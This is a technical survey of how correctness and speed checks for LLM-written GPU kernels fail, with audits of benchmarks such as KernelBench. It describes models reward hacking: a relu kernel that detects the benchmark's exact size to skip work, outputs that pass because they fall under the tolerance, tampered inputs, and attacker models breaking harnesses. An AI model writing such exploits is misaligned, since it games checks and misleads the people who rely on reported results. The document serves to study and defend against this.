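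When the model assigns high confidence to its finding of a new kind of cheat, KernelGuard adds a fixed rule to detect it. Catching later copies then takes almost no effort, and a person can read the rule to see why it rejected a submission. This suits a competition well because entrants are likely to reuse a successful trick many times.

Three competitions for AMD GPUs received 182,798 submissions over 32 days. Before KernelGuard was introduced, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were identified as cheats, compared with 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) afterwards. This is a large drop, but the comparison has no control group. A few agents submitting the same trick thousands of times could account for much of the earlier rate, and some of them might have stopped without KernelGuard. Both rates also exclude any undetected cheats.

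The rule-based part of KernelGuard is a free Python package. It has a default profile and a strict one, which catches more cheats and is meant for review. Operators can change its thresholds and compare its verdicts with those of human reviewers. The package also includes a server through which AI agents can call the detector. But a cheating agent can install the package too, and adjust a kernel until the rules no longer flag it. The physical speed limit is harder to get around by rewriting code, and operators can keep the language model's instructions private.

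### Running the same input several times

Wafer requires repeated runs of a kernel to agree bit for bit, a check that doesn't rely on a list of known tricks. The startup added it after one of its agents wrote a kernel for AMD's MI300X GPU that combined a linear layer, dropout and softmax, with a measured speedup of 104.89x. According to Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), the kernel requested 65,792 bytes of the fast memory shared by groups of threads, 256 more than the GPU has. AMD's software launched it anyway, and it returned garbage after 0.020 ms.

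The garbage output passed the correctness test because the correct values were far smaller than the test's absolute tolerance. A softmax over 16,384 classes gives each class about 0.00006 on average, and the tolerance was 0.001, so almost any small numbers would have passed.

Wafer noticed the kernel because it was impossibly fast. The company calculated its speed as roughly 1,000 times the GPU's peak, which seems far too high. The matrix multiplication alone takes about 69 billion operations, so finishing in 0.020 ms would require about 3,400 trillion operations per second. AMD gives a peak of about 163 trillion for 32-bit arithmetic, which puts the kernel at about 20 times the peak. That is still impossible, and a speed-of-light check would have rejected it.

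Wafer's check for hidden streams already ran each kernel several times, so comparing the outputs added little work. The comparison exposes this kernel because the contents of the extra 256 bytes change from run to run.

The same comparison would reject some legitimate kernels. Many kernels sum numbers with atomic additions, in which several threads add to the same place in memory in whatever order they finish, so rounding can change the last bits of the result. One kernel on Sakana AI's leaderboard does this, with each group of 32 threads adding its subtotal to a shared output. It could give correct results every time and still fail the comparison. Wafer would then report that the kernel had failed silently or had a race condition, a bug in which threads interfere with each other. Adding whole numbers atomically or taking a maximum avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on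 the order.

A harness could allow small differences between runs, but it would have to measure them relative to the size of the output. The garbage output would have passed again under the correctness test's absolute tolerance of 0.001. Comparing runs also can't catch a kernel that cheats the same way every time, such as one that always returns zeros.

### False alarms and unknown exploits

Checks for cheating have already flagged honest developers. METR ran a public challenge to write a fast Triton kernel for a kind of running total, and Claude reviewed each entry for cheating. *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* is an entrant's account of adding num_stages=2, a standard Triton setting that can hide delays in reading memory. The kernel passed the correctness tests. Claude's review called it legitimate and found no evidence of cheating, but the system still reported reward hacking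 and kept the entry off the leaderboard.

This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish what went wrong. Since the verdict contradicted the review, the fault may lie in the code that turned the review into a decision. The entry was slightly slower than the entrant's earlier version, processing about 423,000 elements per second. The entrant worries that such mistakes will lead people to avoid legitimate optimizations that look suspicious.

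The existing rules cover only part of the problem, though looser ones would reduce false alarms. The KernelBench developers keep a set of deliberately cheating kernels, all based on tricks that models have already used, and test their harness against it after each change. The set includes kernels that reuse the reference's results, tamper with the inputs, or move work to another stream. The developers warn users that "if the model can reward hack, it will find ways to reward hack", and advise them to be suspicious of any speedup above 2x. They also say they don't inspect or endorse the results others report with KernelBench.

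Zhong and colleagues tried to find unknown exploits before anyone used them. They had one language model attack KernelBench's harness and another repair it after each successful attack. They kept a repair only if a legitimate solution still passed. They then asked a stronger model to carry out exploits from published reports. It succeeded 62% of the time against the original harness and 0% against the repaired one. When it had to find its own exploits, the rates were 76% and 0%. This is the best result so far for an automatic defense, but it covers only the attacks these models tried.

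One repair to KernelBench blocked real exploits but also blocked load_inline, the PyTorch function that compiles a CUDA kernel from a string. Legitimate kernels often can't run without it. The error went undetected because Zhong and colleagues, to save time, used only the PyTorch reference as the legitimate solution, and the reference contains no CUDA code, so it never calls load_inline. For another benchmark, the team had a language model write new solutions after each repair, which takes longer but tests more of what honest developers do.

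## Accepted kernels tested again, 2026

Thousands of kernels had passed the old test harnesses before better ones were introduced. Between June and November 2026, researchers published six studies that retested such kernels or examined the checks that had accepted them. The reported shares of bad kernels range from about 1% to about 70%. Much of that spread comes from disagreement about what a kernel has to do.

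### Kernels with known bugs

One way to test a correctness check is to run it on kernels whose faults are already known. For *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (June 2026), Sarkar assembled 24 small kernels, 15 correct and 9 with a planted bug. The bugs imitate mistakes that language models make when they turn a formula into code. For example, a GELU, a common activation function, lacks its factor of one half, and a matrix multiplication overwrites its running total instead of adding to it.

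Sarkar ran each kernel on 30 random cases in 32-bit arithmetic and 30 in 16-bit. The sizes varied between cases and included awkward ones such as 3, 7 and 1,025. A high-precision oracle, which computes in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds to the kernel's format, supplied the correct answers. This procedure caught all 9 faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. Sarkar then added one correct and one faulty kernel, and got the same verdicts on five GPU models.

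One of the softmax kernels shows why the sizes matter. It reads each row in a block whose length is a power of two, so it has to pad shorter rows. The padding should be minus infinity, whose exponential is 0 and adds nothing to the sum, but this kernel pads with 0, whose exponential is 1. For the row (0, 0, 0), the right answer is 1/3 for each entry, but with one padded number the kernel divides by 4 and returns 1/4. A row of 256 numbers needs no padding, so the kernel computes it correctly. The kernel failed 6 of 10 cases at awkward sizes and none of 10 at regular ones, so testing more random values at a regular size would never expose the error.

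A set of 24 kernels can show that such bugs exist but, as Sarkar acknowledges, not how often language models write them, because no model wrote the planted bugs. The perfect scores also don't rule out substantial error rates. Even if the kernels were a random sample, catching all 9 buggy kernels would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 72%, and raising no false alarms on the 15 correct ones would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 18%.

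Sarkar also reports that a standard check at one fixed size accepts all nine faulty kernels, which is hard to believe for some of them. Without its factor of one half, GELU returns 1.68 instead of 0.84 for an input of 1, far outside KernelBench's tolerance. In November, Li, Song and colleagues (2026), a different group from the CUDA-L1 team, tried eleven test methods on the extended set in *KernelMutate*. All eleven, including an adaptation of KernelBench's original check with five random inputs, caught all ten bugs. Two of the more demanding methods also flagged 7 of the 16 correct kernels.

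The same paper plants faults on a much larger scale. Its authors took 90 kernels that had passed and used software to make one small change at a time, for example to a constant, an index or the limit of a loop. Programmers call this mutation testing. It produced 1,646 altered kernels:

| Outcome | Altered kernels |
|---|---|
| Unusable, for example because the code didn't compile | 571 |
| Change with no effect on the tested behavior | 9 |
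| Caught by five random inputs | 539 |
| Passed, but a further search found an input that exposes the change | 77 |
| Passed, and the search found nothing | 450 |

The five random inputs missed 77 of the 616 changes shown to be real faults, or 12.5%. The true share could be as high as 49% if all 450 undecided changes were also real faults. Specially structured inputs exposed 69 of the 77, while more random inputs exposed only 5.

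*Measuring the Checker* (2026) had applied the same technique in September, using 124 rules for planting faults. The paper released the altered kernels as KernelBench-M so that anyone who changes a benchmark's tests can measure whether the new tests catch more faults.

Both collections consist of ordinary bugs. Neither measures how well a check detects a kernel that recognizes the test and behaves differently in it.

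### A faster baseline and hidden inputs

*KernelBench-Verified* includes an example of such a kernel. In July, researchers at Meta and Stanford collected new kernels for KernelBench from seven language models, with five attempts per task. They scored the fastest correct one under KernelBench's usual rules and again with two changes.

In their first change, the researchers made the reference faster by turning on a PyTorch setting that KernelBench leaves off. The setting sends 32-bit matrix multiplications through tensor cores, units in recent NVIDIA GPUs that multiply small matrices very quickly. It uses a format called TF32, which keeps fewer digits of each number. When the setting was off for the reference, a candidate could turn it on, call NVIDIA's own library, and get a large speedup without containing a better kernel.

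The second change was a hidden test suite. The standard test inputs lie between 0 and 1. The hidden suite uses these inputs unchanged and multiplied by 3, 0.01, and −1. A kernel must pass on all four versions to count as correct.

GPT-5.5 had the best overall result, but its geometric mean speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x. No model beat PyTorch on average at any of the three levels in the retest. On level 2, the faster TF32 baseline lowered GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the hidden inputs lowered it further to 0.85x. On level 1, where many tasks contain no matrix multiplication, the hidden inputs alone lowered its speedup from 1.37x to 1.17x.

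Most of the overall drop is therefore not evidence of faulty kernels. It is also debatable whether the new baseline is fairer, because a kernel that does full 32-bit arithmetic is now compared with a less precise reference. The researchers also ran the models in BF16, for which PyTorch uses tensor cores by default, and GPT-5.5 reached 1.63x on level 2. Kernels from the same model can look slower or much faster than PyTorch depending on the number format.

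The hidden inputs did expose some kernels that were simply wrong. GPT-5.5's relu kernel had a speedup of 374x. It checks whether the input has exactly 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, the size in the task. If so, it returns the input unchanged, which is correct only if no number is negative. At any other size, it runs a proper relu kernel. It fails on the negated inputs because it returns −0.5 where it should return 0. This is hard to explain as an accident, since the size check's only purpose is to skip the work in the benchmark.

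Another GPT-5.5 kernel failed because of a well-known numerical mistake that human programmers also make. It computes a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, and subtracting two nearly equal numbers loses most of their digits. The error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

The four transformations are fixed, so once they are public, a model that knows them could write a shortcut that still passes under all four. The researchers therefore suggest having a language model read each kernel and design inputs meant to make it fail.

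### Six suspicious kernels

After both changes, 453 kernels still passed and beat PyTorch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each read all of them. Both judges flagged the same 6 kernels, GPT-5.5 flagged another 34, and Claude another 8. The researchers reviewed the 6 by hand and cleared 2, whose only fault was a loop that stops at the size given in the task. They classified the other 4, or 0.9% of the 453, as genuine hacks:

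- **Hinge loss, 8.3x.** The task multiplies each prediction by a target for its column, but Kimi K2.6's kernel uses the target for its row. The result is an average over about a billion random predictions, so the mix-up changes it by far less than the tolerance.
- **Cumulative product, 4.3x.** GPT-5.5's kernel stops working on a row once the running product reaches exactly zero, and leaves zeros in the remaining places. With inputs between 0 and 1, this happens within about 150 of the row's 32,768 numbers.
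- **NetVLAD, 1.1x.** This network scales 32 vectors to length 1, joins them, and scales the result to length 1 again. Gemini 3 Flash's kernel skips the last measurement and divides by √32. That is correct unless one of the vectors is zero.
- **LSTM, 1.02x.** The reference starts from random hidden values, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's version starts from zeros. After 512 steps the difference has almost vanished.

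None of these is as blatant as the relu kernel. The error in the hinge loss kernel looks like a simple indexing mistake, because a kernel with the right index could save the same intermediate results. The LSTM version gains almost nothing, and the reference gives a slightly different answer each time.

The cumulative product kernel is correct for every finite input. It stops only when the product is exactly zero, and zero times any finite number is zero. Long runs of numbers above 1 therefore would not break it, contrary to the warning in *KernelBench-Verified*. Only a NaN or an infinity later in the row would change the answer, so whether this kernel is a hack depends on whether it has to handle those values.

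The researchers had models write the four kernels again from a prompt that left out the test inputs and exact sizes, and the faults disappeared. The result is promising, but the researchers tested only four cases and didn't compare them with new attempts from the original prompt, so some of the faults might have disappeared anyway.

### Twelve gates

The largest audit concerns ordinary bugs. In August, *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) retested 2,638 Triton kernels from the public training data for Dr. Kernel, Liu and colleagues' model. The sample included only kernels that had a recorded speedup and that Shah and Shrestha's software could compile. The training data doesn't record correctness separately, so a recorded speedup is the only sign that a kernel had been accepted.

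Shah and Shrestha wrote twelve tests, which they call gates. Two of them, for gradients and hardware limits, didn't apply to these kernels. The gates that matter most are:

| What the kernel has to do | Kernels that failed | Share of kernels to which the gate applied |
|---|---|---|
| Return NaN and infinity in the same places as the reference | 868 | 34.2% |
| Give correct values for ordinary inputs, zeros, and very large and very small numbers | 608 | 23.6% |
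| Work at other sizes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Keep a 32-bit running total when the inputs are 16-bit | 352 | 13.8% |
| Keep rounding errors within a bound calculated from the length of the sum | 351 | 13.7% |
| Return identical output in five runs | 126 | 4.9% |

In all, 62.1% of the kernels had at least one violation. Shah and Shrestha put more weight on the 39.5% (1,043 kernels) that would fail at any tolerance. These include kernels that lose a NaN, change their output between runs, crash, or return a block of memory that the next call will overwrite. One matrix multiplication kernel of the last kind had a recorded speedup of 4.04x. It saved time by returning the same block on every call, so a second call would overwrite the first result even if the program still needed it.

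These figures depend heavily on the gate for NaN and infinity. Without it, the 39.5% falls to 8.7% and the 62.1% to 42.9%. Even the 8.7% is open to some dispute, because it includes kernels whose output varies between runs, which can also happen with correct kernels that use atomic additions.

KernelBench's original check accepted 2,472 of the 2,638 kernels, but 1,487 of those failed the new gates. Only 14 kernels passed the gates and failed KernelBench's check. If a new test includes everything in the old one and adds more, they can disagree only when the new test rejects a kernel that the old one accepted. Shah and Shrestha are therefore wrong to argue that a merely stricter check would have disagreed in both directions. The lopsided result shows that the gates cover nearly everything KernelBench checks, but not that the additional requirements are reasonable.

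Their other evidence is better. They ran KernelBench's own code on 1,030 of the kernels, and the result matched their copy of the check 98.5% of the time. They also traced 31 disputed kernels by hand and found 16 clearly broken, 8 whose status depended on the tolerance, and 7 outside the scope of the audit. One of the broken kernels returns NaN for an ordinary input of a million. Seven kernels of their own passed all the gates that applied, though they had used six of those kernels to set the tolerances.

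They also tested 213 kernels marked correct in Sakana's archive. All of them failed at least one precision gate, which is unsurprising because they were written only for 32-bit numbers. Leaving precision aside, 43 (20.2%) had a violation, and 37 of those failed at new sizes. Only one gave wrong values on the varied inputs. The memory exploit of February 2025 doesn't seem to have been typical, at least in this small part of the archive.

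### What a kernel has to handle

A kernel can easily lose a NaN by accident. The usual maximum function on a GPU returns the other input when one is NaN, so a relu written as max(x, 0) turns NaN into 0, while PyTorch's relu returns NaN. This difference hardly affects the speed.

Shah and Shrestha argue that the reference defines correct behavior. Each kernel is supposed to replace a particular PyTorch module, so if the module passes a NaN on and the kernel doesn't, the kernel has changed the program's behavior. When they trained a network with their own kernels, a NaN near step 250 revealed that the network's internal state was growing out of control. A kernel that replaced the NaN with an ordinary number would have hidden the problem.

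The tasks supply only finite inputs and don't include an instruction to preserve NaN. The other audits are more lenient, since *KernelBench-Verified* treats differences in NaN handling as arguable errors and *KernelMutate* assumes finite inputs. Shah and Shrestha's stricter standard is right for kernels meant for real training runs, but 39.5% is much too high as a measure of how often a harness accepted kernels that failed the stated task.

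The audits disagree about whether a kernel must work at sizes it wasn't written for. Sarkar and Shah and Shrestha count a failure at a new size as a fault. *KernelBench-Verified* deliberately keeps the sizes fixed because much of a kernel's speed comes from being written for specific sizes. One of the two kernels that its researchers cleared always loops over 64 channels, so the compiler can write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate values in the GPU's fastest memory. The kernel runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, but with 65 channels it would ignore the last one without raising an error.

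Varying the sizes and varying the values expose different faults:

| Kernel | What it looks like | Negated inputs at the usual size | Usual inputs at a new size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relu that returns its input at one size | Deliberate exploit | fails | passes |
| Softmax that pads with zeros | Ordinary bug | passes if the row needs no padding | fails if the row needs padding |
| Hinge loss that confuses rows and columns | Ordinary bug | passes | fails if the matrix is small |
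| Loop over exactly 64 channels | Intended specialization | passes | fails above 64 channels |

A harness that tests only new sizes would reject the legitimate specialization and accept the relu exploit. A reasonable compromise would be to let kernels specialize but require them to report an error at any size they don't support. The harness could then accept these errors and count wrong answers as faults.

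In the second half of *KernelMutate*, the choice of contract more than triples the failure rate. The paper retested 838 published kernels from CUDA-L1, Sakana's archive and KernelBench's own samples. Of these, 548 passed a test with five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.0001. Further tests found faults in 136 of the 548 (25%) when the inputs were 32-bit numbers, as in the original tasks. Another 362 failed only on 16-bit numbers, including 359 that didn't run at all on them. Counting both groups gives a failure rate of 91%, but the publishers had never promised that the kernels would accept 16-bit inputs.

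The 25% figure is more serious, though it also includes disputable cases. One CUDA-L1 solution for relu writes its result over its own input. The output is right, but any later step that needs the original numbers gets the wrong ones. Inputs without negative numbers can't reveal this because relu leaves them unchanged. Testing with more random inputs barely helped in this audit either. Across all 838 kernels, 5 inputs exposed 177 failures and 32 exposed 179.

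### Whether the kernel does the work

One of those 838 candidates, an image network called MobileNet, defines a CUDA kernel that its main function never calls. PyTorch does all the computation, and the candidate passed all 24 scored tests. When the researchers connected the kernel, it returned an output of the wrong shape. Comparing outputs in the original tests could not have found this bug, because the kernel never ran in them.

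In another November paper, *KernelAudit*, the same group (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by defining a contract with three parts: the output must be correct, the candidate must do the main computation itself, and the timing must cover all the work. They labeled 716 candidates by these rules and compared the labels with the verdicts of six harness checks, including those of KernelBench, robust-kbench and KernelGym.

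To test the second part, they look for library calls that do a large share of the work, replace the output of those calls with random noise, and run the candidate again. If its final output changes by more than 0.1%, the answer depends on the library. Unlike KernelGenBench's test, which disables the new kernel, this test can also catch a candidate that leaves only the hard steps to PyTorch.

The audit passed 172 candidates, failed 397 and left 147 undecided. Most failures involved library use. Among the kernels from CUDA-L1 and Sakana's archive that a harness had accepted and the audit could decide, 56% to 71% violated the contract. The audit found evidence of forbidden library use in 52% to 68% of these kernels, and of wrong output in only 4% to 10%. The six checks also rejected 5% to 12% of the candidates that the audit passed.

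The researchers added the ban on library calls themselves. They acknowledge that the original prompts contained no general ban, and KernelBench explicitly let models leave some operations to PyTorch. Many of these failures are therefore neither bugs nor cheating under the rules the models were given. The figures are still useful for judging how often a published speedup comes from a new kernel.

Two human reviewers labeled a sample of 120 candidates without seeing the audit's verdicts. Their labels imply a violation rate of 44% to 52% for the same accepted kernels. The audit failed about 96% of the candidates that the reviewers considered bad, but also about 37% of those they considered clean. Some of these disagreements are about what the contract allows. The audit failed one handwritten kernel in which NVIDIA's library does 99.6% of the work, while the reviewers passed it because its description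 discloses that the matrix multiplications are unchanged.

*KernelAudit* reports no timing violations among the 716 candidates, but this is weak evidence because its timing check missed the one kernel with a hidden stream that the researchers had planted to test it. The audit also left a CUDA-L1 solution for task 80 undecided because the task was on its list of tasks with trivial answers. The correct answer to task 80 is always zero, and the solution replaces the function that runs the network with one that returns a stored zero. This looks like an exploit. The human reviewers also found an ordinary bug in the solution: a second copy of the network returns nothing.

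Requiring clear evidence for all three parts lets fewer bad kernels through but leaves many more tasks without an accepted kernel. When the researchers used their audit to choose one candidate for each of 232 tasks, it accepted one for only 62 (27%). One of the 62 was bad, and another had no human label. The six existing checks supplied a candidate for 40% to 91% of the tasks, but 15% to 41% of those candidates were bad.

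### Faster alone, but not in use

A kernel can satisfy all of these contracts and still be useless if the program around it runs no faster. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, measures this. Agents worked on 43 kernel tasks and saw only the speedup of the kernel by itself. The kernel was then put into a full network and scored on how fast the network trained, but the agents never saw this score. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint the paper alongside their later work in *SpecBench*.

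A result counted as reward hacking if the visible speedup was above 1 and the hidden one was 1 or less, or if the hidden test failed. 73.8% of the results met this definition. Without any countermeasure, the rate was 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between visible and real success grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 search steps to 57.8 after 100.

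The definition covers much more than cheating. If an activation function takes 2% of the time in a training step, a legitimate kernel that halves this time shortens the step by only 1%, which is easily lost in the variation between runs. If the measured training speed is then slightly lower than before, the result counts as hacked. Other cases are more suspicious, such as kernels that gain speed by switching off the gradient calculations that training requires. Zhao and colleagues also count specialization to a few sizes as an exploit, while *KernelBench-Verified* calls it good practice. The 73.8% figure shows that speedups measured in isolation are a poor guide to training speed, but it doesn't measure how often the agents cheated.

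In another test, the agent reviewed its own progress for signs of hacking. When it had a 15% chance of doing a review after each step, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 61.5%. With chances of 10% and 20%, the rate rose slightly. The drop at 15% may be due to chance, since there is no obvious reason for 15% to work when 10% and 20% don't. Reviewing after every improvement in the visible score lowered the rate to 59.1%, but the same method made hacking more common on a separate set of algorithm problems.

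In September, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used this design to study agents produced by repeatedly rewriting the program around a language model. The rewrites were selected for their scores on other kinds of tasks. On 38 combinations of a kernel and a training setting, later agents hacked less often than earlier ones, although nobody had selected them for that. The experiment doesn't identify which rewrites reduced the hacking.

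## How large an error to allow

Any harness that compares outputs has to decide how far a correct kernel may stray from the reference, and KernelBench's own answer has changed by a factor of 100. The benchmark first set both the absolute and the relative tolerance to 0.01 for every number format. By September 2026, its code allowed 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for the two common 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, according to Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*

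Researchers who build on KernelBench often pick their own error tolerance. Yoo, Saha and colleagues (2026) use 0.0001 in *MKEvolve*, a system that splits a network into parts and writes a kernel for each. *KernelBench-Verified* uses 0.001 and Sakana's robust-kbench uses 0.00001, while *Measuring the Checker* still treats 0.01 as the official value. The shares of correct KernelBench kernels that two papers report may therefore not be comparable.

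Human-written tests for production libraries can be looser still. In *Beyond atol and rtol*, Shi (2026) found an absolute tolerance of 10,000 in a test for Liger-Kernel, a library of Triton kernels for training language models. A test in vLLM, which runs language models, allowed 0.5 at most sizes, and this helped hide a wrong memory offset that corrupted outputs. Shi also searched the histories of 11 libraries and estimated that developers loosen tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tighten them. This is understandable, because developers are held up when a test rejects a correct kernel but not when a test is too loose.

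### Outputs smaller than the tolerance

If every correct output is smaller than the absolute tolerance, a kernel can return zeros and pass. Wafer's garbage softmax got through for the same reason. Agarwal and colleagues checked the first 60 level 1 tasks of KernelBench and found four where zeros pass in BF16, two of which also accept zeros in 32-bit:

| Task | Largest correct output | Zeros at 0.0001 (32-bit) | Zeros at 0.01 (BF16) |
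|---|---|---|---|
| 23, softmax | 0.000004 | pass | pass |
| 37, Frobenius norm | 0.00004 | pass | pass |
| 53, minimum | 0.0036 | fail | pass |
| 39, L2 norm | 0.0068 | fail | pass |

Two of the researchers' own generated kernels had already passed the check because the tolerance was too loose. Both were for the softmax task, where each row has 393,216 outputs that should add up to 1, so the average output should be about 0.0000025. For two days, the researchers considered the first kernel, with a speedup of 1.741x, their best result. It cut each row into 384 blocks of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each block separately, so each row added up to 384. Each output was about 384 times too large but still only about 0.001, well within the BF16 tolerance.

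The second kernel had a speedup of 283x and wrote only 0.3% of its output. Each of its rows added up to 0.0026, which is 1,024 / 393,216, so it probably computed one block of each row correctly and stopped. The researchers investigated it only because no kernel could move the data that fast.

The two kernels came from ordinary sampling at temperature 0.8 (a setting for how randomly a model picks its words), with no training or search that rewarded speed. Their errors look like indexing mistakes that people also make. KernelBench's source code checker didn't flag either kernel, because it looks for library calls and neither contains any.

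METR's filter of February 2025 would already have removed all four tasks for this weakness, because it dropped any task with all outputs between −0.01 and 0.01. Longer softmax rows make the problem worse, because the outputs still add up to 1 and so are smaller on average. *Measuring the Checker* found that a tolerance of 0.01 can let through an error of up to 39% on a softmax over 64 numbers, and an error of 2,500 times the correct output on a softmax over 393,216. The mistake is also easy to repeat. In the first draft of Agarwal and colleagues' own benchmark, the largest output of one task was 0.0125, barely above the tolerance.

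Their main remedy is to measure the error of the whole tensor relative to its size:

relative error = ‖candidate − reference‖ / ‖reference‖

The relative error is ‖output − reference‖ / ‖reference‖, where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squares. Suppose the reference is (0.00005, 0.00004, 0.00006) and a kernel returns three zeros. No number is off by more than 0.00006, so the kernel passes at an absolute tolerance of 0.0001. But its relative error is exactly 1, as it would be for any nonzero reference. A kernel that is 0.1% off everywhere has a relative error of 0.001. Agarwal and colleagues require less than 0.02.

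An average over the whole tensor can hide a few bad numbers. In a million outputs of equal size, 300 could wrongly be zero and the relative error would be only √(300 / 1,000,000), or 0.017. The researchers therefore also require the largest single error to stay below 5% of the largest output. They also check how much of the output the kernel wrote and whether known properties hold, such as softmax rows adding up to 1.

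*KernelBenchX* (2026) uses other whole-tensor statistics for quantized tasks, which store numbers in very few bits. One is cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two outputs and ignores their size. For the softmax task, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the measures work out roughly as follows:

| Output | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.0001 | Row sum | Relative error | Cosine similarity |
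|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | passes | passes | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| Softmax in separate blocks | passes | fails | 384 | 383 | nearly 1 |
| One block per row, then zeros | passes | passes | 0.0026 | nearly 1 | 0.05 |
| 1/393,216 everywhere | passes | passes | 1 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

The last row shows a kernel that ignores its input. It passes the row-sum check and would reach the cosine similarity that *KernelBenchX* requires, which is 0.90 to 0.95 depending on the task. The benchmark would still reject it, because it also caps the average error relative to the output at 5% to 10%. Only the relative error exposes all four kernels.

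### Where honest error comes from

Tightening the tolerance until every bug fails isn't an option, because correct kernels have errors too. Each number in a matrix product is a sum of n products, x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ, and the GPU rounds as it goes. The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error that one rounding can cause. It is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, in 32-bit arithmetic and 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004, in BF16. The standard bound, as Shi gives it, is

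|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ nu / (1 − nu) · (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|)

The first factor is roughly nu, because a product that enters the sum early can go through about n roundings. The bound holds only if nu is below 1, and in BF16 nu reaches 1 at 256 terms. A kernel that adds up a thousand ones in BF16 gets to 256 and stays there, because BF16 cannot represent 257 and each further addition rounds back down. Most kernels with BF16 inputs therefore keep the running total in 32 bits and round it to BF16 once, at the end.

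Roundings go up as well as down, so they partly cancel. If the errors average zero, whatever errors came before, a factor of about λ√n · u is enough, where λ sets the level of confidence. For 131,072 products, the length of the sums in the matrix task described earlier, λ = 7 keeps the chance of a larger error below 1 in 100,000. (The thousand ones break this assumption, because they all round the same way.)

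Take two sums in 32-bit arithmetic, a short one and a long one, whose products have sizes of about 1 and random signs:

| | 64 products | 131,072 products |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of the result | 8 | 360 |
| Worst-case bound on the error | 0.0002 | 1,000 |
| Bound with √n and λ = 7 | 0.0002 | 20 |
| Typical error if the kernel adds one product at a time | 0.000001 | 0.002 |

Actual errors are far below the bounds because positive and negative terms cancel, which keeps the running total small. The long sum's typical error is still about 2,000 times the short one's. Among thousands of long sums, some will be close to zero, where the relative part of the tolerance adds almost nothing. For those sums, a tolerance of 0.0001 would reject a correct kernel. A tolerance of 0.01 would accept it, but would also accept a kernel that computed the short sum in FP16.

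A relative tolerance solves this only when all the terms have the same sign. The rounding error grows with the sizes of the terms, but the tolerance grows with the size of the result, which can be tiny if the terms cancel. *Measuring the Checker* shows this with a sum over 4,096 terms. When the inputs had mixed signs, scaling them up by 300 made a correct kernel fail at a tolerance of 0.01. When they all had the same sign, the kernel passed even with much larger values. So harsher test inputs, which expose more bugs, also need a different tolerance.

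*KernelBench-Verified* found that a strict limit can make results look misleadingly good. Tightening the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 mainly removed level 1 tasks with long sums, which made the speedup over the remaining tasks look better. The paper attributes the failures to ordinary rounding error, which it estimates at about 0.00012 for a sum of a million terms, but that estimate uses double the correct unit roundoff. Rounding error also can't explain failures on the softmax task, which the paper includes among the affected operations, because softmax outputs there are so small that an output of all zeros would pass at 0.0001.

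### Limits that fit the task

One option is to calculate the tolerance from the number formats and the length of the sum. AMD engineers have proposed this for tests that had used a fixed absolute tolerance of 100. Shi reports that their relative tolerance is a safety factor times the largest of three numbers: the unit roundoff of the arithmetic, the unit roundoff of the output format, and the length of the sum times the unit roundoff of the running total. For BF16 inputs and outputs with a 32-bit total, the tolerance is 0.004 times the safety factor for a sum of 64 terms and 0.008 times the factor for 131,072 terms. The final rounding to BF16 determines the tolerance until the sum is very long.

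*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) uses the √n rule instead. It sets the absolute tolerance to at least the precision of the arithmetic multiplied by √n and by the largest reference output, where n is the number of terms in the sum. If the expected rounding error is as large as the relative tolerance, the harness labels the case ungradeable and doesn't count it against the kernel. When the researchers corrupted correct outputs in 17 ways, the tolerance let through at most 2.1% of the corrupted outputs in one setting and 7.0% in another. A check on the output as a whole lowered the second figure to 3.2%.

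Calibration sets the tolerance from measured errors instead of a formula. In June, Sarkar had found that the usual tolerances were 10 to 1,000 times looser than a kernel's measured error. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) then set a separate tolerance for each combination of operation and number format. The procedure runs a correct kernel many times, compares its output with a 64-bit reference, takes the 95th percentile of the largest errors, and multiplies it by 1.5. The tolerance fell from 0.05 to 0.000023 for an FP16 attention kernel, but only to 0.0009 from the same starting value for a 32-bit matrix multiplication.

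The calibrated limits caught 82.4% of 2,467 runs of buggy kernels, up from 73.2%, and raised false alarms on 20 of 1,882 correct runs, up from none. A false alarm rate of 1.1% sounds harmless, but KernelBench rejects a kernel after one mismatch in five trials. If the alarms were independent, about 5% of correct kernels would fail. (They actually cluster on a few operations, which is worse for those and better for the rest.)

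Lin and colleagues calibrate tolerances on the PyTorch reference itself, and give each SOL-ExecBench workload a third number, the share of outputs that must fall within the tolerance. Any share below 100% could let through a kernel that gets only the edges of a matrix wrong. Their harness also rejects an output of all zeros when the reference isn't trivial. The 283x softmax kernel would have passed that check because 0.3% of its output was nonzero, but a properly calibrated tolerance should have stopped it.

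All calibrated limits depend on the inputs used to set them. Shi measured the smallest tolerance that would pass every correct version of one BF16 kernel, the backward pass of RMSNorm, which divides each row by its typical size. That tolerance was 0.00625 for normally distributed inputs and 0.125 for rows close to zero, because dividing by a tiny number magnifies rounding errors.

The reference may also be inaccurate. For one number in that kernel's output, PyTorch in BF16 returned 0.0018158, Liger's kernel returned 0.00146484, and the 64-bit answer was about 0.00146491. Liger's result was thousands of times more accurate than the reference, but the standard comparison rejected it. Shi found that PyTorch's default tolerances reject 24% of correct Liger runs, often because the reference is inaccurate.

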